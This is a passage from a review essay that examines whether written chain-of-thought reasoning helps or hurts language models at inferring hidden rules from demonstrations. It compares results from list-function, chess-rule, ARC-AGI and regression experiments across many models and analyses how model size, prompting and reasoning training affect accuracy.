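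Llama-3.1-405B's result on the running example is more convincing, because the rule it wrote could not have produced its correct answer. A guess would be very unlikely to give the right list, so the model must have inferred the role of the 0 without stating it. This is one chosen case with an unusual prompt, so it shows that the implicit route can override a written rule but not how often it does.

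Zheng and colleagues estimated how often each route leads CoT to a correct answer by examining the items that CoT got right. They counted a correctly inferred rule as success on the explicit route, and a correct direct answer from the same model as success on the implicit route. Cases where only direct answering had succeeded outnumbered cases where only the rule was right by 7.5 to 1 on List Functions and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. They concluded that the implicit route accounts for CoT's correct answers far more often than the explicit route does.

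Direct answering is only a stand-in for what happens inside a model while it writes a rationale. The model may solve an item both with and without a rationale because the item is easy, even if it uses a different internal process each time. The three categories in the analysis also leave out items where the inferred rule and the direct answer are both wrong but CoT is right. If there are any such items, neither the rule nor the direct answer explains why CoT succeeded on them.

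The ratio also depends on how often each method succeeds overall. On MiniSCAN, direct answering got 20.88% of items right across all 16 models. Suppose that models infer the correct rules for 6% of items, slightly above the 5.32% that passed both steps, and that they do so independently of whether direct answering succeeds. Direct answering then succeeds alone on about 19.6% of items and rule inference succeeds alone on about 4.7%, a ratio of roughly 4 to 1. The observed ratio of 3.6 is therefore about what we would expect if CoT were equally likely to succeed in both groups. On List Functions, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 1.3, so the observed 7.5 is better evidence of a rescue. But a ratio doesn't show how many items were in either group, and on that benchmark inferring and applying the rule could account for most CoT successes without direct answering.

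Overall, CoT probably seldom reaches the right answer after a failed step. On MiniSCAN, it did so in 12% to 18% of the cases where the model had failed at one or both steps. *MATHEMAGIC* also suggests that such recoveries are uncommon, because a model that writes down a wrong rule usually follows it. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5-72B had correctly applied its own stated rule in 91.2% of its wrong answers, and the stated rule was the intended one in only 0.6%.

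### Hidden rules in games

A month after the preprint on the nine benchmarks, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested rule inference alone in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed models records of play in chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack, and asked them to state the rules in words. The models had no new inputs to solve, so they could not make up for a wrong rule with a right answer.

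Each game mixed normal rules with invented ones. In poker, for example, a hand of alternating red and black cards might count as a straight, and in the dice game a roll with a prime total might beat everything else. The chess games used eight types of piece. Four moved in ordinary ways, such as any number of squares diagonally, and four followed special rules. Under one special rule, a piece moves any number of squares in a straight line and then two squares vertically. Jin and colleagues generated 225 chess records, each usually 10 to 12 moves long, on boards 8 to 15 squares wide.

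They tested four models with no special training to reason (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) and four reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3 mini). Most of the eight identified the normal rules more than 90% of the time. On the special rules, the reasoning models did consistently worse than the others. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified special rule 1 in chess 55–65% of the time, and the reasoning models less than 25% of the time.

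The retitled conference version, *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, gave exact scores and added o1 and a newer DeepSeek-R1. The scores don't quite match the text. The table lists 48% for DeepSeek-V3 and 34% for DeepSeek-R1, along with averages over the six special and six normal chess rules.

| Model | Reasoning model | Special rule 1 (%) | Average, special rules (%) | Average, normal rules (%) |
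|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 56.67 | 41.3 | 99.0 |
| o1 | Yes | 19.33 | 16.9 | 99.2 |
| o3 | Yes | 21.33 | 17.1 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 48.00 | 30.6 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Yes | 34.00 | 13.7 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Yes | 38.00 | 16.8 | 97.1 |

The averages support the claim better than special rule 1 does, since the models without reasoning training scored about twice as high in both families. We can learn little about inference from the normal rules, because most of them are standard chess moves that any model would have learned in pretraining.

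GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test, judged whether each stated rule matched the true one, using a majority vote over three attempts. Three people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. But all 100 were on rules that o3 had written, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o was too lenient with its own wording.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment compares different models rather than one model with and without CoT. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step on the chess games, its average on the special rules barely changed, from 41.3% to 41.6%, unlike the losses in the nine-benchmark comparison. The large deficits appeared only in models trained to reason, which may also differ from the others in size and training data. For example, the original test used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3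 has.

Jin and colleagues also examined where the written reasoning went wrong. Annotators sorted the failures of three reasoning models by whether the reasoning addressed the wrong question, answered a sensible question badly, or was sound until it misstated the rule at the end. Bad answers to sensible questions made up at least 79% of failures for every model in every game. The most common of these was unnecessary arithmetic, which accounted for 40–61% of all failures. In one rationale about special rule 1, the model calculated a straight-line distance of about 7.28 for a move from b1 to i3 and concluded that the piece could reach any square within a distance of about 8. The move is seven squares along and two up, as the rule requires.

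### Can errors build up over a long rationale?

Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how such mistakes could accumulate. It treats the right answer as a point y* and the model's belief after k steps of reasoning as another point, mₖ. Each step asks a sub-question and gets back some evidence,

gₖ = α(y* − mₖ₋₁) + ε.

Here α measures how well the sub-question targets the remaining error. It is near 1 for a good question, 0 for an irrelevant one and negative for a misleading one. The term ε is random noise with variance σ². The model then moves its belief by a fraction γ of the evidence, so mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γgₖ. If eₖ = mₖ − y* is the error after step k, this gives

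eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε.

A good reasoning step shrinks the old error and adds a little new noise. An irrelevant step adds noise without changing the old error, and a misleading step makes the old error larger. The noise is symmetric, so its sign doesn't matter.

From this, Jin and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is U-shaped in the number of reasoning steps. Early steps remove the initial error faster than they add noise, while later steps mostly add noise, so the expected error is lowest at one intermediate number of steps.

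Suppose that in the equation γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ² = 0.36, and that the squared error starts at 1. Each step multiplies the squared error by (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and adds γ²σ² = 0.09. The table compares this case with two others in which the quality of the steps drops after step 3.

| Step | α stays at 0.8 | α falls to 0 after step 3 | α falls to −0.4 after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
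| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

When the steps stay equally good, the error levels off at 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.14 and never turns upwards, so the theorem is wrong as stated. Its proof assumes that the accumulated noise grows without limit, but each new step shrinks the noise left from earlier steps, just as it shrinks the original error. Letting α vary randomly around a fixed average doesn't produce a U-shape either. The curve turns upwards only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, for example because the model runs out of useful questions and starts on irrelevant ones.

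The equation also allows reasoning to hurt when the model's initial belief is already very close to the truth. If the squared error starts at 0.05, for instance, the first step raises it to about 0.11 and further steps take it towards 0.14, because a noisy rationale pulls a good belief down to the quality of the rationale. This resembles Zheng and colleagues' explanation, in which a poor written rule overrides a sound implicit answer.

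The mathematics is only an illustration, because Jin and colleagues didn't estimate α, γ or σ from real rationales, and a rule about how a chess piece moves isn't a point with a measurable distance from the truth. Their failure counts also give the theorem little support. They expected reasoning of the wrong length to show up mainly as a misstated final rule, but such misstatements were the rarest kind of failure in most of the tests, at 1.0–7.6% of failures.

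### Steering the rationale

If the content of the reasoning causes the losses, better content should reduce them. Jin and colleagues tried three changes to the reasoning models' prompts. The first was a template for listing the pieces or cards, proposing rules, and checking each rule against the input. The second was a sample passage of reasoning that showed how to look for patterns and changes, and ended with a remark that no maths was necessary. The third was a limit of 1,000 tokens on the whole reply. The table gives average accuracy on the six special chess rules.

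| Model | Original prompt (%) | Template (%) | Sample reasoning (%) | 1,000-token limit (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17.1 | 22.3 | 45.1 | 30.1 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 36.3 | 16.6 | 41.2 |
| Grok-3 mini | 10.6 | 13.6 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 29.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.6 | 10.3 | 22.9 | 14.0 | 21.6 |

Of all the changes, the sample reasoning helped every model most, and for Grok-3 mini and QwQ-32B it worked slightly better alone than with the others. The length limit added 13 points for o3 but only 3 for DeepSeek-R1. These results suggest that the kind of reasoning mattered more than the amount. This agrees with the finding that irrelevant filler did less harm than real rationales on MiniARC and COGS.

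The sample reasoning targets the most common mistake Jin and colleagues found, so it is partly a hint about the answer. No special chess rule involves a calculation more complicated than counting squares, and a model told this can discard many wrong rules. The same advice would mislead a model on a list puzzle whose rule involves addition. Jin and colleagues also tried the combined prompt with o3 on 20 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and its score rose from 45% to 65%. That is only four more problems, too few to show that the method works elsewhere.

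With all three changes, o3 beat the 41.3% that GPT-4o had scored with the original prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 matched it. But the published chess results don't include GPT-4o with the same changes, so it is unclear from them whether long reasoning is an advantage once the prompt helps the model avoid its most common mistake.

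## Models trained to reason before answering

In Jin and colleagues' games, models trained to reason were worse than ordinary ones at stating unfamiliar rules. It is still reasonable to expect such training to help, because a model that checks its own work can propose a rule, notice that a demonstration contradicts it and try another, which ordinary models seldom do in writing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but point out that a longer rationale also puts more text between the demonstrations and the answer. Later evidence suggests that reasoning training removes much of the loss from CoT and sometimes turns it into a large gain, although some small models still do worse when they reason.

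### Three reasoning models on the 2025 benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. None of the three models could answer directly, so their answers are compared with direct answers from four ordinary models. The token total in the last column counts each token the model wrote as one and each prompt token as a quarter.

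| Model | How it answered | MiniARC (%) | COGS (%) | RAVEN (%) | Average (%) | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Directly | 23.49 | 20.40 | 23.67 | 22.52 | 199 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Directly | 26.71 | 24.40 | 25.34 | 25.48 | 202 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Directly | 27.52 | 30.80 | 21.05 | 26.46 | 190 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Directly | 24.83 | 36.00 | 24.31 | 28.38 | 199 |
| QwQ-32B | After long reasoning | 18.70 | 13.00 | 8.82 | 13.51 | 1,737 |
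| o1-mini | After long reasoning | 30.20 | 10.60 | 15.25 | 18.68 | 3,072 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | After long reasoning | 28.86 | 24.00 | 27.56 | 26.81 | 2,432 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that direct answering matches or beats long reasoning on these tasks, at about a twelfth of the cost. That is sound advice for choosing among these seven models. But the table doesn't show whether reasoning training undoes the harm from CoT, because most of the reasoning models in it have no counterpart without that training.

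DeepSeek's two models allow a fairer comparison because both have 671 billion weights and DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained model as V3. On the three benchmarks, V3 averaged 26.5% when it answered directly and 12.8% with the CoT prompt, while R1 averaged 26.8%. Reasoning training therefore roughly doubled the average score with written reasoning, but only raised it to about the level of V3's direct answers.

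Although the averages were equal, R1 beat V3's direct answers by 6.5 points on RAVEN, where CoT had hurt ordinary models most, and trailed them by 6.8 points on COGS. On MiniARC it was ahead by two puzzles. The other two reasoning models also did badly on COGS, scoring less than two-thirds as much as the weakest ordinary model. Reasoning models may do worse on COGS because its formulas follow conventions, such as the order of the terms, that a model can copy from similar demonstrations more easily than it can state.

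QwQ-32B and o1-mini are harder to judge. QwQ-32B scored 13.5%, while direct answers averaged 10.9% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 22.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. o1-mini's score also falls between the direct scores of GPT-4o mini (15.7%) and GPT-4o (23.2%). Comparing the two reasoning models only with four strong ordinary models probably made them look worse than comparing them with the ordinary models most closely related to them would have.

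### A gain on ARC-AGI

The closest later test suggests the opposite. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, compared direct answering with CoT on DeepSeek V3.2, a successor to V3, with its separate mode for lengthy reasoning switched off. The direct prompt asked for a JSON object with a single field for the output grid. The CoT prompt added a "reasoning" field before it and an instruction to use that field, much as Zheng and colleagues' prompt did. They ran both prompts at temperature zero on the 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI's public evaluation set.

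The model solved 120 puzzles with the reasoning field and 62 without it, a CoT gain of 14.5 points. The 95% interval is 9.75 to 19.25 points and accounts for both prompts being tested on the same puzzles. Each prompt ran only once, but Moghe and Chin estimate that a repeat would shift a score by only about 2 points. They also tested both prompts with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 99 of the puzzles.

| Model | Tested by | Puzzles | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
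|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Zheng and colleagues | 835 | 15.93 | 12.81 | −3.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking off | Moghe and Chin | 400 | 15.50 | 30.00 | +14.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking off | Moghe and Chin | 99 | 15.15 | 32.32 | +17.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | Moghe and Chin | 99 | 17.17 | 28.28 | +11.11 |

The two DeepSeek models have almost the same direct scores, but the CoT score more than doubled from one to the other. A good explanation has to account for why only the CoT score rose substantially.

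Different puzzles are unlikely to be the reason. The 835 items in the 2025 test match the number of test grids in ARC-AGI's public training and evaluation sets combined, so about half of them should be the puzzles that Moghe and Chin used. If V3 had gained 14.5 points on that half, it would have solved about 61 more of those grids with CoT than without it. But it solved 26 fewer overall, so it would have had to solve about 87 fewer on the other, easier half. That is hard to believe, because V3 solved only 133 grids in the whole test when answering directly. The evaluation puzzles are harder on average, though, so there was probably some improvement in direct answering too, despite the equal direct scores.

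The layout of the grids is a more plausible explanation for the gain. Moghe and Chin labelled the rows and columns of each grid, and Zheng and colleagues' published prompts do not mention such labels. A model can use labels to identify exact cells in its rationale, but they are less useful to a model that answers at once. Xu and colleagues had already found that grid format could change GPT-4's score as much as worked solutions did. If layout explains the gain, the 2025 loss was partly due to how the grids were presented, and a better prompt would have helped the older models too. Running the 2024 version of V3 with the 2026 prompts would settle this, but Moghe and Chin tested only the newer models.

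General reasoning training is another possible explanation for the gain. Moghe and Chin note that V3.2 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and switching off its thinking mode does not undo that training. The costs they report support this explanation. A direct answer cost about $0.002 per puzzle and a CoT answer about $0.004. At $0.38 per million output tokens, the difference is about 5,000 tokens, or between 2,600 and 7,900 after allowing for rounding. V3's CoT replies on ARC-AGI averaged 800 tokens, so V3.2 probably wrote at least three times as much as V3 even with its thinking mode off, and it did much better. If the answer's distance from the demonstrations were the main problem, the longer rationales should have done more harm.

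The gain could also come from contamination. The evaluation puzzles have been public since 2019, and there is some evidence that ARC-AGI material has reached training data. Moghe and Chin treat the direct score as a rough check, since a model that had memorised the output grids could write them down without reasoning first. The direct score was 15.5%, so the model can't have memorised many. But the check would miss a model that had trained on people's explanations of the puzzles or on programs that solve them. Such a model might recall the rule only when it could write about the puzzle first, and the gain would then measure recall rather than learning from the demonstrations.

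The Qwen result makes a cause specific to DeepSeek unlikely, but Qwen3-235B is also a recent model and was tested with the same grid layout, so either factor could still matter. Reasoning training seems the most likely main cause, because it explains both the longer rationales and why only CoT improved, though the layout may have contributed. If reasoning training is the main cause, the loss in 2025 came mostly from the poor rationales that models wrote then, and pattern-based tasks are not inherently unsuited to written reasoning.

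### Testing written rules as programs

When a model writes an ordinary rationale, nothing outside the model checks the rule it proposes. Moghe and Chin built a system that checks rules by running them as code. Five copies of V3.2, called explorers, study the demonstrations separately and summarise the patterns they find. Five more copies, called definers, each read all the summaries and write a Python function that turns an input grid into an output grid. The system runs every function on the demonstrations. A function that gets at least half of them right, but not all, goes back to the definer that wrote it for one revision. The system then ranks the functions by their scores on the demonstrations, merges those that predict the same test grid, and submits the two best predictions.

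With one attempt each, the system solved 54.75% of the puzzles and CoT solved 30.00%. With two attempts, the system solved 57.50%. The comparison with CoT is still unequal, because the system cost $0.25 per puzzle, about 60 times as much as a CoT answer. Moghe and Chin did not test how well CoT would do with the same budget, for example by sampling 60 rationales and taking a vote. They also chose the number of explorers by looking at results on the same 400 puzzles, which may have inflated the score slightly.

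Removing the scratchpad, which let the definers think between steps, lowered the two-attempt score by 5.75 points. Removing the revision step lowered it by 0.75 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The number of explorers mattered more. With one explorer, the score never exceeded 45.5%, whatever the other settings.

On most puzzles, either most of the five functions were right or none were, so the system usually failed by not finding the right rule rather than by choosing the wrong function. As with the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, inferring the pattern therefore remained harder than executing it, even though this system had ten agents and a computer executed the functions.

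Moghe and Chin then let each definer request new explorers when its function kept failing. This raised the two-attempt score to 67.25%, at a cost of $0.62 per puzzle.

One puzzle shows why checking a rule against the demonstrations is not enough. The solver must draw a border of the right thickness around a set of nested shapes. All five functions from the original system computed the thickness from the gap between shapes and the difference between their colour numbers. This formula gives the right thickness in all five demonstrations, but on the test grid it gives 5 cells instead of 4. The correct rule, which uses the size of the innermost shape, also fits all the demonstrations. In the improved system, four of the five definers made the same mistake. The fifth eventually flagged its formula as doubtful and requested explorers to examine shape, and they found the right rule.

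The list puzzle has a milder version of this problem, because "after the first 0" and "after the first single-digit number" both fit its demonstrations. Checking can't separate two rules that agree on every demonstration, so the solver also needs a sense of which rules a puzzle's author is likely to use. A person, for example, would probably find a formula that subtracts colour numbers contrived.

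Prompts can supply some of that sense. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)*, had models follow a fixed procedure adapted from 1980s expert systems. The model describes the data more abstractly, matches that description to a prepared list of solution types, and refines the match into an answer. On List Functions and 1D-ARC, this beat direct answering, CoT and Tree-of-Thought, and it improved results for both DeepSeek-R1 and ordinary models. Like the sample reasoning that Jin and colleagues gave their models, the prepared list contains knowledge about the task, so the improvement shows the value of good guidance rather than what a model can work out by reasoning on its own.

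### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many recent models let the user switch reasoning on or off, so the same model can be tested with and without it. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) makes this comparison in two experiments on learning from examples.

The experiment closer to a pattern-based task involves sorting messages into folders. Each message has six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it requests a payment or concerns travel. A hidden rule requires certain values for two of these properties. Messages that meet both requirements go into folder A and the rest into folder B. There are 60 possible rules, from 15 pairs of properties with four combinations of values each. The model reads a description of this family of rules and some sorted messages, then estimates how likely each of four new messages is to go into folder A.

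Nguyen and colleagues scored the answers by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always answered 25% would score about 0.19. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.078 after 32 sorted messages with reasoning off, and 0.022 after 20 messages with reasoning on at its low setting. Its reasoning was short, with a median of 142 tokens.

With reasoning off, the model could still read the messages, as it answered questions about single properties correctly at least 97% of the time. It probably struggled to keep track of which of the 60 rules the examples had eliminated, which is much easier in writing. This is good evidence that reasoning can help a current model infer a rule from demonstrations. However, the prompt listed the possible kinds of rule. On a list puzzle or an ARC-AGI grid, the solver has to come up with the candidates too.

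Nguyen and colleagues left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 out of this experiment because it wrote out its working even with reasoning switched off. Ariel and colleagues had the same problem in their tests on school maths.

The other experiment uses the simplest case of linear regression, estimating a single mean. A prompt might describe a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60, whose mean was drawn from another normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. It then lists numbers from the first distribution, such as 548 and 431, and the model has to predict the next one.

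The best prediction is a weighted average. The hint about the mean counts as much as 60² ÷ 30² = 4 observed numbers, so the answer is (4 × 510 + 548 + 431) ÷ 6, or about 503. If the hint had a standard deviation of 10, it would count as much as 36 observed numbers, and a good predictor would stay very close to 510.

The table shows each model's typical error (root mean squared error) after four observed numbers. Nguyen and colleagues tested every model on the same 200 problems.

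| Model | Broad hint (SD 30), reasoning off | Broad hint, reasoning on | Narrow hint (SD 10), reasoning off | Narrow hint, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 24.2 | 20.1 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.6 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.5 | 19.9 | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 11.0 |
| Optimal formula | 19.9 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

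With reasoning on, the first four models matched the optimal formula almost exactly. With reasoning off, they gave the narrow hint too little weight, and their errors were two to three times as large. The Opus comparison is the cleanest because its two runs differed only in the reasoning setting. For the three models with public weights (Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss), the runs also differed in other ways, such as the software that served the model or how the researchers extracted its answer.

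OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights, is the exception, because reasoning doubled its error with the broad hint. A few very bad answers probably caused this, since four misses of about 340 among 200 answers would produce an error that large. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 2% of the model's replies were far from the optimal prediction because of arithmetic mistakes, such as swapping the weights of the hint and the observed numbers.

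The model also had trouble when there was no hint and it only had to average the numbers. Its error rose from 19.0 with 32 numbers to 24.7 with 64, while the optimal error fell from 10.0 to 7.4. With more numbers to add up, it had more chances to make a mistake.

Ai2's Olmo 3 7B Think, a small model that always reasons, had a different problem. It wrote an average of 9,215 tokens per reply, but this long reasoning didn't make it use the demonstrations. When it had seen only one number, it repeated the mean from the hint in 57–80% of its replies. With the narrow hint and four numbers, its error was 28.8, higher than that of any model in the table with reasoning off.

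Size alone does not explain these failures, because Qwen3.5 9B reached the optimum and is less than half the size of gpt-oss-20b. Reasoning mode also does not guarantee that a model reasons. The researchers could not run Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning off, yet it skipped reasoning in 28% of its replies when it had the narrow hint and one observed number. Its error in that condition was 27.0, compared with an optimal error of 9.5.

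This experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than the message-sorting experiment, because the weighted average is a textbook formula that the models did not have to find in the demonstrations. Reasoning mostly helped them carry out the calculation, the kind of work for which Sprague and colleagues had already found CoT most useful.

### Worked demonstrations for reasoning models

Cheng and colleagues found that worked demonstrations no longer helped strong ordinary models with mathematics. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, where they gave models up to 128 demonstrations. They tested four ordinary models and four reasoning models on maths problems, questions about detective stories, and simple classification tasks.

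On the classification tasks, ordinary models improved steadily with more examples. On the maths and detective questions, adding worked examples made their results unstable and often lowered their accuracy, even for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, improved with more worked examples.

Chung and colleagues also switched the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, with the same 128 worked demonstrations in the prompt.

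| Model | Thinking mode | Geometry (%) | Number theory (%) | Detective questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | On | 73.07 | 91.30 | 72.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 65.76 | 88.15 | 72.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 67.01 | 84.63 | 69.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 62.63 | 79.81 | 66.88 |

Thinking raised accuracy in five of the six comparisons, by 2.6 to 7.3 points. With thinking off, the model could still imitate the worked demonstrations and write out its steps before answering, so the table compares two amounts of reasoning rather than CoT with direct answering. The gain over a direct answer could be larger.

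When Chung and colleagues raised the number of worked geometry examples from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.1% and its reasoning became 24% shorter. The examples seem to have supplied methods that the model would otherwise have had to work out itself.

When classifying bank customers' queries, models did better with demonstrations that resembled the test question. This resembles the implicit route, where a model matches a new input to familiar ones without stating a rule. On the maths and detective questions, models did worse with similar-looking demonstrations than with dissimilar or unselected ones. Two geometry problems can use nearly the same words but need different methods, so a model that imitates the closest match may follow the wrong steps.

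The order of the examples also mattered for maths, where results varied more between random orders as the number of worked examples grew, but it made little difference on classification tasks. Accuracy rose by up to 5.4 points when the topic changed gradually from one example to the next.

These results apply only indirectly to pattern-based tasks, because maths problems have no single rule that maps every input to its output, and worked demonstrations on a list puzzle would reveal the answer. But the results do show that reasoning models can benefit from long prompts in ways that ordinary models cannot. Zheng and colleagues found that direct answering's lead grows with more demonstrations, but they tested ordinary models, and it is now less safe to assume that the same would happen with reasoning models.

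### New puzzles with ten test inputs each

When a reasoning model solves a public puzzle, such as one from ARC-AGI, it may have worked out the rule or seen it before. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles. The program combines a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action to perform on the selection, such as recolouring everything inside a container. They generated 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count", and checked them all by hand. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs.

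Of eight reasoning models with public weights, all tested in thinking mode, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63.5% of the test grids right. Its predecessor Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size from a year earlier, got 10.5% right. A gap that large between two generations makes it risky to generalise from early reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B and o1-mini, to current ones.

Mondorf and colleagues did not run the models with thinking off, so their results can't show the gain from CoT or why the newer models improved so much. The puzzles are new, but they use a familiar format and familiar basic operations. Several public programs already generate puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, and a developer could have trained a model on their output, which would expose the model to the task without leaking any test puzzles.

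Testing each puzzle on ten inputs shows more reliably whether a model found the right rule than testing it on one, as most of the 2025 benchmarks do. Even the best model solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that got 63.5% of the grids right would solve all ten on 63.5% of the puzzles if it always got either every input in a puzzle right or none, and on only about 1% if its successes were independent. The actual figure lies between these, so many correct grids must have come from rules that were only partly right, or from right rules that the model applied unreliably.

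## Small and large models

In the averaging tests, reasoning brought Qwen3.5 9B to the optimum but misled the larger gpt-oss-20b, so a small model doesn't necessarily reason badly. In the nine-benchmark comparison, however, Zheng and colleagues report that small models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored lower overall and had more trouble with CoT, while large ones such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 occasionally did about as well with CoT as without it. They attribute this to the benchmarks, most of which they consider unlike the training data. Their full results include six model families in more than one size, which makes it possible to check the link with size.

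### Points lost and share lost

The table shows each model's average score over the nine benchmarks, or eight for Gemma 2, which has no ARC-AGI score. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of the GPT-4o and Gemini models, so the order within those pairs is based on their names.

| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) | Share of direct score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 10.6 | −4.9 | 31% |
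| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.3 | 28.7 | −5.6 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 42.2 | 37.4 | −4.7 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 | 11.7 | −6.1 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.0 | 32.1 | −3.9 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.9 | 15.0 | −3.9 | 21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.7 | 24.3 | −7.4 | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5 | 5.1 | −3.4 | 40% |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 32.5 | 26.6 | −5.9 | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 19.7 | −3.9 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 38.7 | 33.5 | −5.3 | 14% |
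| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 35.0 | 28.8 | −6.2 | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.2 | 40.4 | −5.8 | 13% |

The Llama models are the cleanest comparison because Meta released all three together. With CoT, each answered about five fewer items per 100 correctly, even though the largest has 50 times as many weights as the smallest. But without CoT, the 8B model answered only about 15 items per 100 correctly and the 405B model answered 42, so the same drop was a 31% loss for the small model and an 11% loss for the large one.

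Small models therefore lose more as a share, but mostly not in points. The larger model lost a smaller share in every family except Gemma 2. In points, the larger model lost more in Gemma 2, Mistral and GPT-4o, about the same in Llama and Gemini, and clearly less in Qwen2.5.

### Easier and harder benchmarks

The steady loss in the Llama family combines two opposite trends. The next table separates the three benchmarks where direct answering did fairly well (List Functions, 1D-ARC and SALT) from the five where it got at most about a fifth of the items right. It omits SCAN because of the suspected leak.

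| Model | Easier three: direct (%) | Easier three: CoT gain | Harder five: direct (%) | Harder five: CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | −9.3 | 6.2 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8 | −4.9 | 19.4 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.3 | −1.0 | 25.2 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.3 | −7.6 | 8.0 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.4 | −1.2 | 19.9 | −6.3 |

Zheng and colleagues reported that the small models lost far more than the large ones on the easier benchmarks. On the harder benchmarks, the large models lost more because the small models had so few correct answers to lose.

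The 405B model on the harder benchmarks and the 8B model on the easier ones both got about a quarter of the items right without CoT, and both lost 7 to 9 points with it. The loss may therefore depend less on size than on how well a model can already do the task. It seems largest when the model gets about a quarter of the items right without CoT, and small when it gets more than half right or almost none. A larger model would then lose less on a given task only if its size made it competent at that task.

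This hypothesis was drawn from scores that were already known, and results from the other four model families support only half of it. In all four, the larger model lost more than the smaller one on the harder benchmarks. On the easier benchmarks, it lost less in the GPT-4o and Gemini pairs but more in the Gemma 2 and Mistral pairs.

### Scores near zero

Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC-AGI rose from 0.36% with direct answering to 0.48% with CoT, or from 3 to 4 of 835 puzzles. This counts as one of the 16 cases in which CoT did not lower accuracy. With scores this close to zero, one extra puzzle is noise, so the relative improvement of a third is meaningless.

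Mistral-7B's other apparent gains are no more convincing. It went from 2 correct answers in 1,000 to 10 on MiniSCAN, and from 0 in 901 to 9 on 1D-ARC. The zero is suspicious because Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size, solved about 233 of the same puzzles when answering directly. Mistral-7B was probably giving answers that the scoring script could not read. Llama-3.1-8B gained only on MiniSCAN, where it went from 11 correct answers to 23, which is also close to zero.

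Excluding these four cases, CoT raised accuracy 12 times in the whole comparison. Six of those gains came from four large models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o). The other six came from GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini, and three of those six gains were on SCAN.

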